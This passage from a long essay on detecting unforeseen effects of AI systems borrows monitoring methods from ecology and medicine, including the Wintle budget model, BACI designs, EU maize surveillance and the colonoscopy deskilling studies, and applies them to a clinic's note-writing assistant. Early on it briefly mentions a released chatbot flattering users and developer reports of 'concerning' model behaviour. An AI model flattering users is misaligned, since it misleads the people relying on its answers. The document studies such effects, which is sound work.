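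A published warning about a risk does not show that leaving the risk unmeasured was careless. Researchers have described so many possible failures of AI systems that someone can find an earlier warning for almost anything. A manager deciding on a release in April 2025 would have had a very long list of published concerns and no indication of which one was about to matter. OpenAI's decision is open to a stronger criticism, because its own testers had said that this particular model seemed wrong.

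The clinic group could close some of this gap with little effort. For each worry that anyone raises, it could write down the measurement that would reveal the problem, or note that it has none. It would then at least know which worries it was not monitoring. Suppose a doctor remarks at a planning meeting that colleagues may stop reading the drafts, and the comment goes into the minutes but not the risk assessment. The software already logs whether a doctor edits each draft, so someone could calculate the share signed unedited every month. If another doctor suggests that patients may hold things back because of the microphone, the entry would probably be "none", since the logs contain only what patients did say.

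### Effects missing from the list

These cases are public because someone discovered an effect and someone published it. The systems described here come from only two companies, which reflects disclosure more than whose systems cause the most trouble. According to Fortune, in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly or published less would have a shorter list and might look safer.

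The list also over-represents the kinds of effects that people already knew about. Users could complain about flattery because they knew what flattery was, and Anthropic could search for break-ins because it knew what a break-in looked like. Unforeseeable effects are harder to recognise, so fewer of them would appear in the list even if they were common. These cases therefore don't show that nearly all the effects of AI systems are foreseeable.

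Sudden changes are also over-represented. The flattery and the faults in Claude began on particular days, and users could compare the new behaviour with what they remembered from the week before. If doctors at the clinics gradually became worse at taking a patient's history because the software was doing the writing, the change would be harder to notice, since each month would seem much like the last.

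The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason. A list of effects that began in 2025, compiled in December 2026, leaves out every effect that takes more than two years to discover. Mercury in the predatory fish at La Grande took far more than two years to peak, and by December 2026 ChatGPT had been available for only four years.

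## Dividing effort between known concerns and open-ended watching

An organisation with a fixed monitoring budget has to divide it between checking the risks on its list and looking for anything else. The cases of mercury, acid rain and sick Tasmanian devils show that both kinds of monitoring can be useful, but not which kind should get the next dollar. Ecologists have been arguing about that for twenty years.

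### The case against monitoring without a hypothesis

Nichols and Williams, in *Monitoring for conservation* (2006), object to a common kind of programme that counts many species and waits for a statistically significant decline before acting. Detecting a decline this way often takes several years, and by then the species may be much closer to extinction. The counts also don't show what would reverse the decline, so the agency has to pay for a second study. Nichols and Williams suspect that some agencies like this arrangement because asking for more data is easier than making a hard decision.

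They prefer targeted monitoring, as in the American duck-hunting programme. Targeted monitoring can still cover a wide area. The programme's aerial survey spans about 3.6 million square kilometres, but every count helps set the next year's hunting rules.

Nichols and Williams accept that open-ended programmes have caught surprises, such as the decline of farmland birds in Britain. But they argue that nobody can rely on a programme to do so, and that conservationists already know of more problems than they can afford to solve. Targeted monitoring also catches surprises. The duck survey, for example, revealed an unexpected decline in pintails. Nichols and Williams would not abolish existing open-ended programmes, and they allow for new ones where too little is known to form a useful hypothesis. A clinic group in its first year with a note-writing assistant is nearly in that position.

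Formal studies mostly weigh against open-ended monitoring. Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues, in *How monitoring matters for nature conservation* (2025), report that money spent on monitoring has rarely achieved more than the same money spent directly on conservation. But these studies typically estimate how much one more fact would improve a manager's decision, which is possible only for facts somebody has thought to ask about. Bennett, Maxwell and colleagues, in *When to monitor and when to act* (2018), say that their version of the method cannot count the value of discovering an unknown threat. The evidence against open-ended monitoring therefore depends partly on how researchers measured its value.

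Helmstedt and colleagues also give the best-known success of open-ended watching, the discovery of the ozone hole through routine measurements of the atmosphere. That discovery was very valuable, but it is a single, hand-picked example.

### A model of the choice

Wintle and colleagues accept that no programme will reliably catch the unexpected. They think the useful questions are how much likelier open-ended monitoring is to catch a surprise, and how much that surprise would cost. Their model gives the expected net benefit, V, of spending an amount v on targeted monitoring and the rest of the budget on open-ended monitoring:

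V(v) = R[1 − (1 − q₁(v))(1 − q₂(B − v))] − fC(1 − p₁(v))(1 − p₂(B − v))

They illustrate it with an invented threatened insect that has about 200 colonies.

| Symbol | Meaning | Insect example |
|---|---|---|
| B | The whole monitoring budget | $100,000 |
| v | The part spent on targeted monitoring, leaving B − v for open-ended monitoring | To be chosen |
| R | The benefit of managing a known problem better | 10 colonies gained |
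| q₁, q₂ | The chance that targeted (q₁) or open-ended (q₂) monitoring delivers that benefit | At most about 0.8 and 0.3 |
| f | The chance that an unforeseen harmful event happens | 0.01 |
| C | The loss if neither programme detects the event | 100 colonies |
| p₁, p₂ | The chance that targeted (p₁) or open-ended (p₂) monitoring detects the event if it happens | At most about 0.05, with p₂ higher than p₁ |

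In the first half of the formula, which covers known problems, (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) is the chance that both programmes fail, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. The second half is the expected loss from a surprise that both programmes miss. All four probabilities rise with spending, usually more slowly as spending grows.

Comparing the two extremes gives a simple condition. Spending everything on open-ended monitoring beats spending everything on targeted monitoring if

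p₂ − p₁ > (R/fC)(q₁ − q₂)

with each probability taken at the full budget. The left side is the extra chance of catching a surprise. The right side is the chance of solving the known problem that the manager gives up, multiplied by how much that problem matters compared with the expected loss from a surprise. If the known problem matters half as much, and targeted monitoring is 60 percentage points likelier to solve it, open-ended monitoring has to be at least 30 points likelier to catch the surprise.

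The dispute is about whether p₂ is larger than p₁. If targeted programmes catch as many surprises, as the pintails might suggest, the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold. Wintle and colleagues expect open-ended monitoring to do better because it usually covers more species, places and variables, but they give no measurements of either probability. They looked for an open-ended programme whose founders had set out this reasoning before spending the money, and found none.

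### Where the gain comes from in the insect example

Spending the whole $100,000 on targeted monitoring gains the insect 7.0 colonies on average, compared with 2.05 when all of it goes to open-ended monitoring. The best split is about 57% targeted and 43% open-ended, which looks like a good argument for watching for surprises.

This argument is much weaker than it looks. The expected loss from surprises is only one colony (0.01 × 100), and open-ended monitoring has at most about a 5% chance of preventing that loss, so catching surprises can save no more than about 0.05 colonies on average.

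Nearly all the gain from mixing comes from the known problem. With both programmes near their limits, surprises would account for less than a tenth of it. Targeted monitoring alone has an 80% chance of delivering the ten colonies. If the open-ended programme independently has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 86% (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), adding an expected 0.6 colonies.

Even the 0.6 figure assumes that the two programmes fail independently, but the same bad weather or hidden colonies could easily make both fail. If open-ended monitoring succeeded only where targeted monitoring would have succeeded too, mixing them would gain at most 0.05 colonies, and the example would give almost no reason to mix.

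In the example, the best plan for a total budget below about $70,000 is to spend everything on targeted monitoring. That programme gets close to its 80% ceiling at around $60,000, after which another dollar buys more elsewhere. Wintle and colleagues caution that this is not a general result. It depends on how quickly each programme improves with its first few thousand dollars. An organisation that already holds years of unexamined records may find its first hours of open-ended monitoring very productive.

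### A surprise a thousand times as costly

The insect's surprise is cheap, so it is worth seeing what happens as C rises and everything else stays the same.

| Loss from an undetected surprise (C) | Expected loss (fC) | How much larger p₂ must be than p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 colonies | 1 | 5 (impossible) |
| 200 colonies, every one in existence | 2 | 2.5 (impossible) |
| 10,000 colonies | 100 | 0.05 |
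| 100,000 colonies | 1,000 | 0.005 |

At the original values, the condition requires two probabilities to differ by 5, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1. When C is a thousand times larger, a difference of half a percentage point is enough. Open-ended monitoring detects about 5% of surprises at the full budget, so it would then be the better choice if targeted monitoring detected fewer than 4.5%.

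The insect has only 200 colonies, so a loss equivalent to 100,000 colonies makes sense only if extinction is far worse than losing the colonies one by one. The decision cannot change unless the loss from the surprise is equivalent to at least 10,000 colonies, fifty times as many as exist. For an AI system in wide use, it is easier to imagine a surprise fifty or even a thousand times as harmful as a known fault. But C is the hardest number to check, and anyone who wants more open-ended monitoring can justify it by choosing a large enough value.

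A high C does not improve the monitoring. In the last row, a manager who spends the whole budget on open-ended monitoring still misses 19 out of 20 surprises, so the expected loss falls only from 1,000 colonies to 950. Limiting the damage in other ways, such as a slower release, might be a much better use of the money.

The model also overstates the benefit of both kinds of monitoring, because it assumes that detecting a surprise prevents the whole loss. At Glen Canyon, officials knew about the threat from smallmouth bass and still refused to release cool water. The formula also leaves out the work of investigating false alarms, which would be greater for a programme that watches many indicators.

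### Estimates and guesses for AI systems

| Input | How an organisation could get it for an AI system | How good the figure would be |
|---|---|---|
| q₁, q₂ | Calculate how likely a check is to reveal a known problem of a given size | A sound estimate |
| R | Multiply the harm a known problem does by the share that better information would prevent | A reasonable estimate |
| f | Count how often past releases needed urgent, unplanned repairs | Perhaps right to within a factor of ten |
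| p₁, p₂ for effects that appear in the records | Plant invented examples and count how many the reviewers find | A reasonable estimate |
| p₁, p₂ for effects that leave no record | No good method | A guess |
| C | Compare with the worst surprises so far | A guess |

Wintle and colleagues argue that people can estimate how often surprises happen even though they cannot say what the next one will be. An agency can look up how often it had to pay for an urgent, unplanned remedy. A large AI developer could do the same with its past releases, provided it also counted the releases that caused no trouble, which the public record leaves out. A clinic group with its first AI product has no such history, so it would have to use a figure from other groups. Last year's rate may also be a poor guide to a product that has changed several times since.

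An estimate of the chance of detection needs a deadline. Wintle and colleagues point out that a new disease becomes easier to detect as more people show symptoms. A gradual change in how doctors work also becomes easier to detect as it grows. A programme might have a 10% chance of catching such a change within three months and an 80% chance within three years. If the harm is already serious by the three-year mark, only the 10% figure is much use.

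When C is large, it affects the result more than any other input, and it is only a guess, so no organisation should expect the formula to produce a precise split. The formula is more useful in reverse, for working out what someone would have to believe to justify a given split. Wintle and colleagues imagine park managers who conclude that watching for new diseases is worthwhile only if the loss from missing one would be over 1,000 times the gain from better control of a known fungus, and open-ended monitoring is twice as likely to detect it. Those two claims are easier to debate than whether open-ended monitoring is a good thing.

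### Twenty years of watching modified maize

The European Union has tried to require both kinds of monitoring by law. Under a 2001 directive, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop for cultivation must submit a plan for monitoring it after approval. Smets, Alcalde and colleagues (2014) explain the division in *The use of existing environmental networks for the post-market monitoring*. Case-specific monitoring covers risks and uncertainties identified in the assessment before approval, and the plan needs it only if the assessment identified any. General surveillance looks for harm that the assessment did not anticipate, and every plan must include it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on these plans, concluded in 2006 that general surveillance cannot be driven by hypotheses.

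The scheme has been tried longest on MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide against two moths whose caterpillars bore into the stalks. Farmers have grown it in Europe for more than twenty years, now almost entirely in Spain. The assessment identified one potential harm, that the moths would evolve resistance. Monsanto, which developed the maize, monitored that risk and also carried out general surveillance voluntarily, because the crop was approved in 1998, before the rule requiring it.

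The monitoring of MON 810 maize relied mainly on a questionnaire. Each year, interviewers asked farmers to compare about 250 fields of MON 810 with ordinary maize on 25 points, from germination to the number of birds. For most points, farmers could answer "as usual" or report a difference, such as less or more, earlier or later. *Results from ten years of post-market environmental monitoring* (Bertho, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,627 questionnaires from eight countries. The team, which included Monsanto staff, found higher yields, fewer fallen plants and less spraying against insects, all of which they expected, and no unexpected harm.

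The expected results show that the survey could detect large changes that farmers notice, but it was much less suited to detecting effects that are rare or hard to see. Bertho and colleagues counted a change only if significantly more than 10% of fields showed it, so an effect that farmers reported in 5% of fields, about 130 of them, would have been recorded as no effect. Farmers' knowledge also limited the survey. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, written for EFSA by Messéan, Devos and colleagues (2026), notes that 86% of farmers who reported heavy attacks by the moths could not tell the two species apart.

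Fewer farmers now take part as well. Bertho and colleagues report a response rate of about 98% for 2006 to 2015. EFSA's *Annual post‐market environmental monitoring report on the cultivation of genetically modified maize* gives about 51% in Spain for 2016, and by 2024 the rate was 38%.

### The weed that the questionnaire did not ask about

Teosinte, a wild relative of maize from Mexico and Central America, has become a serious weed in Spanish maize fields. It might cross with genetically modified maize and produce a weed that makes its own insecticide. The government of Aragon advised farmers about teosinte in 2014. That year officials also learned of teosinte in a field of insect-resistant maize at Bujaraloz, according to MITECO, Spain's environment ministry. Tests on one plant found none of the inserted genes.

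According to the campaign group Testbiotech, none of this reached European regulators through general surveillance. In *Transgenic maize cultivation in Spain*, the group says that the company's annual reports did not mention teosinte and that Testbiotech was the first to alert the European Commission. Testbiotech opposes the crop, but EFSA's own criticisms support part of its account. EFSA has asked since 2021 for a question about teosinte, but the 2024 questionnaire did not include one. According to the French food safety agency Anses, in a passage quoted by the campaign site Inf'OGM, the company considers teosinte a general farming problem that has no place in a safety report on MON 810.

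The company is right that the maize did not bring the weed. Messéan and colleagues also consider the risk from crossing negligible, and Spanish authorities have found no crosses with MON 810 in the field. But the questionnaire's design is flawed because it asks whether MON 810 fields have more weeds than ordinary maize fields. Teosinte grows in both, so a farmer with a severe infestation could truthfully answer "as usual". A survey that only compares the new product with the old one can miss a change in the surroundings that makes the product riskier.

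The other parts of general surveillance had gaps too. In 2024 seed companies in Spain recorded 436 complaints from farmers, and attributed none of them to the maize's resistance to insects. EFSA could not judge how well the complaint system worked, partly because farmers are asked to report damage "higher than expected" without being told how much that is. The company did not include the word "teosinte" in its search of the scientific literature. Smets and colleagues, writing for the industry, listed 205 existing monitoring networks, such as bird and butterfly surveys, and concluded that they could serve only as secondary sources of baseline information. Spanish authorities reached a similar view in 2025 about the networks that track pollinators, because these do not record where farmers grow the maize.

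### What finding nothing is worth

Messéan and colleagues conclude that the 2024 report contains no evidence of unexpected harm, and that none has emerged in more than two decades of cultivation. They suggest that the company could drop the questionnaire and rely on a better complaint system and better literature searches. Bertho and colleagues had proposed much the same, arguing that the survey took a lot of effort to collect answers of "as usual".

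The more likely the surveillance was to detect a harm, the more reassuring twenty years without a finding should be. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance of some unlisted harm. If the surveillance would have caught it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would have caught it one time in twenty, the chance falls only to 9.5%. The higher detection rate may be about right for a large change that farmers can see, while the lower one seems closer for a subtle effect on a rare butterfly. Dropping the questionnaire is sensible in either case, since a survey that can't detect an effect is no use for finding it, but the lack of findings is a reason to stop worrying only about the large, visible change.

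Case-specific monitoring, by contrast, has produced a warning. In a standard laboratory test, the insecticide should stop more than 99% of caterpillars from developing. For one of the two moths, the Mediterranean corn borer, the figure among caterpillars from Girona in north-eastern Spain was 95.7% in 2022, 93.1% in 2023 and 91.8% in 2024. Farmers' fields there had already suffered unexpected damage in 2021. Messéan and colleagues think resistance may be evolving but do not consider it established.

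They can also say precisely how the resistance testing falls short. EFSA wants it to detect resistance genes once they make up 3% of the total in the moth population, but in 2024 the detection limit for the other species, the European corn borer, was 7.8%. Nobody set a comparable standard for general surveillance, so a company could meet the legal duty every year without anyone being able to tell whether its surveillance would catch an unexpected effect. An organisation that funds open-ended monitoring should decide in advance what the monitoring should be able to detect.

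### A split for the clinics

Suppose the 40 clinics can spend 100 staff hours a month monitoring the note-writing assistant, and software handles the privacy audit. Checking a note for factual errors takes ten minutes, so 100 hours would cover 600 notes. A defensible plan for the first year is to spend 70 hours a month on these checks and 30 on open-ended monitoring.

The main reason is that the last 30 hours of checking add very little. Checking 420 notes instead of 600 increases the typical chance error in the measured rate by only about a fifth. Suppose errors doubled from 2% of notes to 4%, and the group investigated whenever a month's count was more than two standard errors above normal. Its chance of noticing in the first month would be about 88% with 600 notes and 71% with 420. Within three months, the chance would be over 99% with 600 notes and about 98% with 420, so the smaller sample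 would mainly slow detection.

Whether those two points are worth giving up depends on the stakes. Suppose a doubling of errors would cause 20 worse decisions a month and has an even chance of happening during the year. An unlisted effect, like patients holding things back because of the microphone, would cause 100 a month, and the group guesses that the chance of one is one in ten. The expected harm from each is then 10 worse decisions a month. Moving the 30 hours is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching the unlisted effect within three months by more than two points. If the chance of such an effect is one in a hundred instead, moving the hours would have to raise the chance of catching it by about 20 points.

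A rise of two points is a low threshold for a group that currently has nobody looking for unexpected effects. Its records of visits, prescriptions and referrals already exist, so open-ended monitoring takes little effort to start, unlike in the insect example. Anyone who added up the figures would notice the fall in recorded drinking, for example. A rise of 20 points is plausible for effects that show up in the records, but doubtful for those that don't. The split is therefore fairly, though not completely, safe against a wrong guess about how common surprises are.

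The group could spend about 10 of the 30 hours comparing the monthly totals it already keeps and 20 asking staff and patients open questions about what has changed. It should not turn those conversations into a form with 25 boxes. Once someone raises a specific worry the group can measure, such as doctors signing drafts unread, the group should move it to the targeted checks and use the 30 hours for something else.

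A fixed 70–30 split would suit some organisations badly. If the group had only 20 hours a month, it could check just 120 notes and would expect to find two or three errors, too few to measure a change reliably. It should then spend an hour or two on the monthly totals and the rest on notes. But after a major software change, it would have reason to move hours towards open-ended monitoring for a few months, because its knowledge of the old version would be less useful.

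The clinics can also avoid the weakness in the European scheme. Before the year starts, someone outside the monitoring team could put ten invented changes, such as a fall in referrals at six clinics, into copies of the monthly records. The group could require the team to find at least five within three months. If the team finds only two, the group should change how it uses the 30 hours, even if the real records have looked normal all year.

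## Setting a baseline and a comparison group

The clinics plan to spend some of their 30 hours comparing monthly totals, but they can detect a change only if they know what the totals were before the software arrived. Recording a baseline is easy for a listed risk, but for an unpredicted effect someone has to record a quantity before anyone knows it will matter. Hydro-Québec recorded mercury levels at La Grande beforehand because it had learned of the risk from reports from other reservoirs. The scientists who found acid rain at Hubbard Brook had no such warning and no earlier record.

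Rushing to measure everything is a poor way to set a baseline. According to *A Scientific Framework for Environmental Problem-Solving*, a common criticism of ecological assessments is that assessors start collecting baseline data immediately and neglect planning. They can end up counting many species only once, which doesn't show how much the number of each species normally varies.

Looking at places where the same thing has already happened can help. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991), an Australian paper, describes a proposed marina for which researchers compared the organisms at existing marinas with those at natural sites. The clinics could likewise visit a group that has used the software for a year, ask what changed there, and start recording those things before their own launch, though they would learn only about effects the other group had noticed.

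Even with a perfect baseline, you need a comparison group to separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

### Five designs and one set of numbers

Suppose the group had started the software in 20 of its 40 clinics and made the other 20 wait. Beforehand, reviewers found 12 serious errors per 1,000 notes in each half. Afterwards, they found 15 in the clinics using the software and 14 in those still waiting.

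| Design | Calculation | Estimated effect per 1,000 notes | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After only | 15, with nothing to compare it with | None | Nobody knows what is normal |
| Before and after | 15 − 12 | 3 | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Treated against untreated | 15 − 14 | 1 | Differences that existed before the launch |
| Before-after-control-impact (BACI) | (15 − 12) − (14 − 12) | 1 | The two halves might have drifted apart anyway |
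| Random assignment | As for BACI, after drawing lots for who starts | 1 | Chance differences, especially with few clinics |

Errors rose by 2 per 1,000 in clinics that did not have the software, perhaps because a busy winter made everyone hurry. They would probably have risen by about 2 in the other clinics as well, which leaves 1 for the software to explain. A manager with only the before-and-after figures would blame the software for three times as much harm, or 150 extra errors a month across the 20 clinics instead of 50. (Confirming so small a difference would take hundreds of thousands of checked notes, so treat these figures as exact.)

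Comparing only the final figures for treated and untreated clinics gives the same result as BACI (before-after-control-impact) here only because both groups started at 12. If the untreated clinics had gone from 10 to 12, that comparison would have given a difference of 3, while BACI would still have given 1.

A before-after-control-impact (BACI) comparison can also fail if the most enthusiastic clinics volunteered to go first, because they might already have been improving faster than the others. Choosing the first clinics at random leaves such differences to chance, and chance differences shrink as the number of clinics grows.

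### How ecologists arrived at BACI

In 1979 the ecologist Green recommended sampling both an affected and an unaffected area once before a disturbance and once after. In 1984 the ecologist Hurlbert objected that the difference between two places changes all the time, so a change in it between two dates doesn't show that the disturbance caused it. In *Environmental Impact Assessment* (1986), Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker agreed with this objection but thought they could repair Green's design.

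Taking many samples on one day shows how unevenly the animals are spread that day, but not how much the population rises and falls from month to month, which someone could mistake for an effect. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues therefore proposed a design they named BACI, which samples both places at the same time, on many dates before and after the project begins. Each date gives one number, the difference between the two places, and the test is whether the average difference changed once the project began.

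The control site has to be far enough away to escape most of the project's influence, yet close enough to share the same weather and other natural changes. The difference between the sites also has to be steady before the project starts. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues showed how to check this, using data from the sea near the San Onofre nuclear power station in California. In nine years of counts from before start-up, the difference for one small arthropod grew whenever the animals were plentiful. Taking logarithms of the counts, which turns equal percentage changes into equal differences, solved the problem. For a marine worm, the difference was already shrinking during the 30 months before start-up. In such cases, they considered it safer to leave the species out than to guess how the trend would have continued.

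The clinics could run into both problems. If a busy winter raised errors by half everywhere, errors per 1,000 would rise from 20 to 30 at one clinic and from 10 to 15 at another, and a BACI comparison would give an effect of 5 where there was none. The clinics could detect this, or an existing drift, only with figures from many months before the launch.

Underwood (1994), in *On beyond BACI*, called any conclusion from a single control site "illogical". With only two sites, nobody can distinguish an effect of the project from an unrelated change at either site. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues had accepted that a large, lasting local event near the start-up date could mislead them, but thought one very unlikely to go unnoticed at a power station on the open coast. Underwood recommended using several control sites. This is better advice for someone looking for unpredicted effects, because several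 controls show how often untouched sites diverge for no known reason.

Underwood's earlier paper, *Beyond BACI* (1991), pointed out that some impacts change how much a population fluctuates without changing its average. Errors at a clinic could average 12 per 1,000 over a year while swinging between 2 and 22 from week to week, and a comparison of yearly averages would miss this. Even with extra control sites, Underwood found that his designs were generally poor at detecting effects where each place changed in its own way over time.

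### How far the weaker designs mislead

In *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses* (2019), Christie, Amano and colleagues used simulations to measure how much accuracy is lost with a weak study design. They simulated a population, changed it by a known amount, and used each design to estimate the change. To keep the simulation realistic, they took the natural changes over time and the differences between sites from 47 real ecological datasets.

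| Design | Estimates in the right direction | Right direction and within 30% of the true size | Gain in the last figure from using 50 sites of each kind instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After only | About 50% | 9% | None |
| Treated against untreated | About 75% | 20% | 0.3 points |
| Before and after | About 76% | 22% | 0.2 points |
| Random assignment, measured only afterwards | At least 91% | At least 51% | 3.8 points |
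| BACI | At least 94% | At least 66% | 26.7 points |

The after-only design did no better than a coin toss. The last column matters most to anyone with a lot of data, which AI developers usually have. A bigger sample made the weak designs more precise but no more accurate, because their estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong number.

BACI outperformed random assignment only because of how the simulation was set up. Pescott and Stewart (2020), in *Simulation-based study design accuracy weights are not generalisable*, pointed out that the simulated trials ignored baseline data, which ecologists running a trial would almost certainly collect and use. The simulation also favours BACI because Christie and colleagues defined the true effect as the change at the affected sites minus the change at the controls, which is exactly what BACI calculates. Their results are therefore good evidence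 that the simpler designs mislead, but they can't show how often BACI does.

A second study, *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* (Christie, Abecasis and colleagues, 2020), used real data. It reanalysed 49 environmental datasets that had full before-and-after records and controls, as if parts of them were missing. On the scale of the study's model, before-and-after estimates had a typical bias of 0.65, almost as large as the typical true effect of 0.70. Comparing treated with untreated sites had a typical bias of 0.09, and BACI had one of 0.02 or 0.05, depending on the method of analysis.

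The two studies differ on which of the simpler designs is worse. In the simulation, the simpler designs performed almost equally well, but with the real data, having a control gave much better results. The researchers behind the real datasets had planned a BACI study and had probably chosen their controls with care, so a control picked in haste might do much worse. Even so, an organisation that forgot to record a baseline should look for a comparison group.

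Few researchers use the stronger designs. The 2020 study found that BACI and randomised designs together made up 23% of studies testing conservation measures and 36% of those testing social programmes. The share is smaller in research on metal mining in northern regions, where *Evidence of the impacts of metal mining* found six BACI studies and no experiments among 585 articles.

### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

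The best-known evidence that working with AI can weaken a professional's own skill comes from a before-and-after study of records from four Polish centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. They were taking part in a trial that automatically switched the software on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

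Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the launch, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

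The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come and had no record of how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether busier doctors were hurrying.

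The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% from before the software arrived. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without AI. Detection also fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if their high rates that autumn had been due to chance.

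*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is similarly cautious, calling the result an early signal and naming trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. Several of these would be easy to test. Screening was suspended nationwide, so if detection also fell that winter at Polish centres that had never used AI, the software was probably not the main cause.

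In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues report a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

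| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors are the fairer comparison with Poland. Their result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, but a fall of up to about five points is still possible. The inexperienced doctors might have improved over those two years even without AI, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The Norwegian study also used different software and a different measure from the Polish one, and neither study included doctors who never had AI. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether the effect is real. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work both with and without AI in a random order.

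Both studies depended on records that people kept for other reasons. The Polish researchers began collecting their data in April 2022, after both periods had ended, from the descriptions doctors routinely write after a procedure. The Norwegians used a national registry of endoscopy quality. The Polish study depended just as much on the days without AI. If the centres had left the software on every day, the researchers would have had no unassisted colonoscopies to examine, and any loss of skill would have stayed hidden until the software failed.

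### How AI systems lose their comparison groups

The Polish figures also show how a comparison group can mislead. After the launch, the figure was 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 percentage points. But both figures were lower than before the launch. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in the unassisted arms had also been using AI.

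A spillover is an effect that reaches people who are supposed to be untouched. At the 40 clinics, this could happen if a doctor at a waiting clinic copied an error from a note that the software had drafted elsewhere. BACI would subtract that error as if it were part of the background. If 1 of the 2 extra errors per 1,000 at the waiting clinics were a spillover, the software's real effect at the clinics that had started using it would be 2 extra errors per 1,000, not 1. As with any control site, the waiting clinics should go through the same winter as the others but share as few patients and doctors with them as possible.

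People in the comparison group may also use AI on their own. Suppose the software adds 2 errors per 1,000 notes, and 40% of doctors at every clinic already draft their notes with a chatbot that has the same effect. Introducing the software then changes the practice of only the other 60%, so the comparison shows an increase of 1.2 errors per 1,000 notes. That figure is useful to a manager who wants to know the effect of buying the product, but it understates the effect of AI on notes. Correcting for this requires doctors to admit to using a chatbot, which they are unlikely to do if it is against the rules.

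Frequent model updates can also make a comparison less clear, and Rao and colleagues list the pace of change among the obstacles to every kind of AI monitoring. Environmental assessment has a slower version of this problem. *When projects change after assessment*, whose title includes the phrase "creeping baseline", describes operators who propose new phases and extensions after a project is approved. A software baseline can creep too if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Ten updates that each add 0.3 errors per 1,000 notes might all pass, even though together they raise the rate from 12 to 15.

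Finally, a product may become so common that no unaffected group remains. Researchers can then compare heavy users with light ones, but the two groups probably differed to begin with, as in the trial of ChatGPT and loneliness. They can also ask people to stop using the product, as in Norway, but this reveals only effects that become visible after people stop. For changes across a whole society, such as in how people learn to write, old records may be the only comparison left.

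### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered start | Untreated clinics for some months | Late clinics wait for any benefit | The comparison ends when the last clinic starts |
| Group held back | Untreated clinics for years | A few clinics wait much longer | Their doctors may use other AI tools |
| Days without the software | Unassisted work by the same doctors | Disruption | Lasting changes affect both kinds of day |
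| Frozen version | The product as it was | Running old software without later fixes | Reveals changes in the software, not in people |
| Archived samples and logs | Evidence for questions nobody has asked yet | Security and risk to privacy | Cannot recover what nobody recorded |
| Survey before launch | What people did and thought at the time | Patients' and doctors' time | Covers only what someone asked |

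Staggering the start makes sense for the clinics because training all 40 at once would be difficult anyway. Suppose they start in four batches of ten, three months apart, in random order. The later batches then wait three, six and nine months, during which their doctors write up 450,000 visits by hand. If the software saves two minutes a visit, the delay means 15,000 extra hours of work for doctors. If the software does more harm than good, the delay is a benefit, but nobody will know whether it does until the comparison is complete.

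Holding back only four clinics for two years would lose about 8,000 hours on the same assumptions. It would also give a slow effect far longer to appear, but with so few clinics, one unusual one could distort the result. Holding any clinic back becomes hard to defend once the evidence shows that the software helps patients. The group could combine the two approaches by staggering the start and asking the last few clinics to wait longer.

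Frozen versions work best together with an archive. Suppose recorded drinking drops shortly after an update. The company could run the old version on recent conversations and see whether its drafts mention drinking more often than the new version's. If they do, the update is probably responsible. For this test, the company has to keep the old model, its instructions and its settings in working order, and log which version drafted each note. An old version left running in a clinic would miss security fixes, so it is safer to keep it only for tests like this.

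An archive can be small. Keeping 1% of visits would give the clinics 1,000 a month, which is enough to compare common features of the notes but not rare ones. They should pick the visits at random, because an archive of complaints or unusual cases can't show what was normal. For each visit, they would keep the conversation, the first draft and the signed note.

The conversations have no baseline because nobody recorded visits before the software arrived. The group could record some beforehand, but if patients hold things back when a microphone is on, they would do so in those recordings too, and the comparison would show no change. An anonymous survey avoids this problem. In the months before the launch, the clinics could ask a random sample of patients whether they had decided not to tell the doctor something, and repeat the question every few months. The survey takes each patient a minute,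 but the clinics can't run it retrospectively because few patients will remember a year later what they left out.

### What privacy law allows clinics to keep

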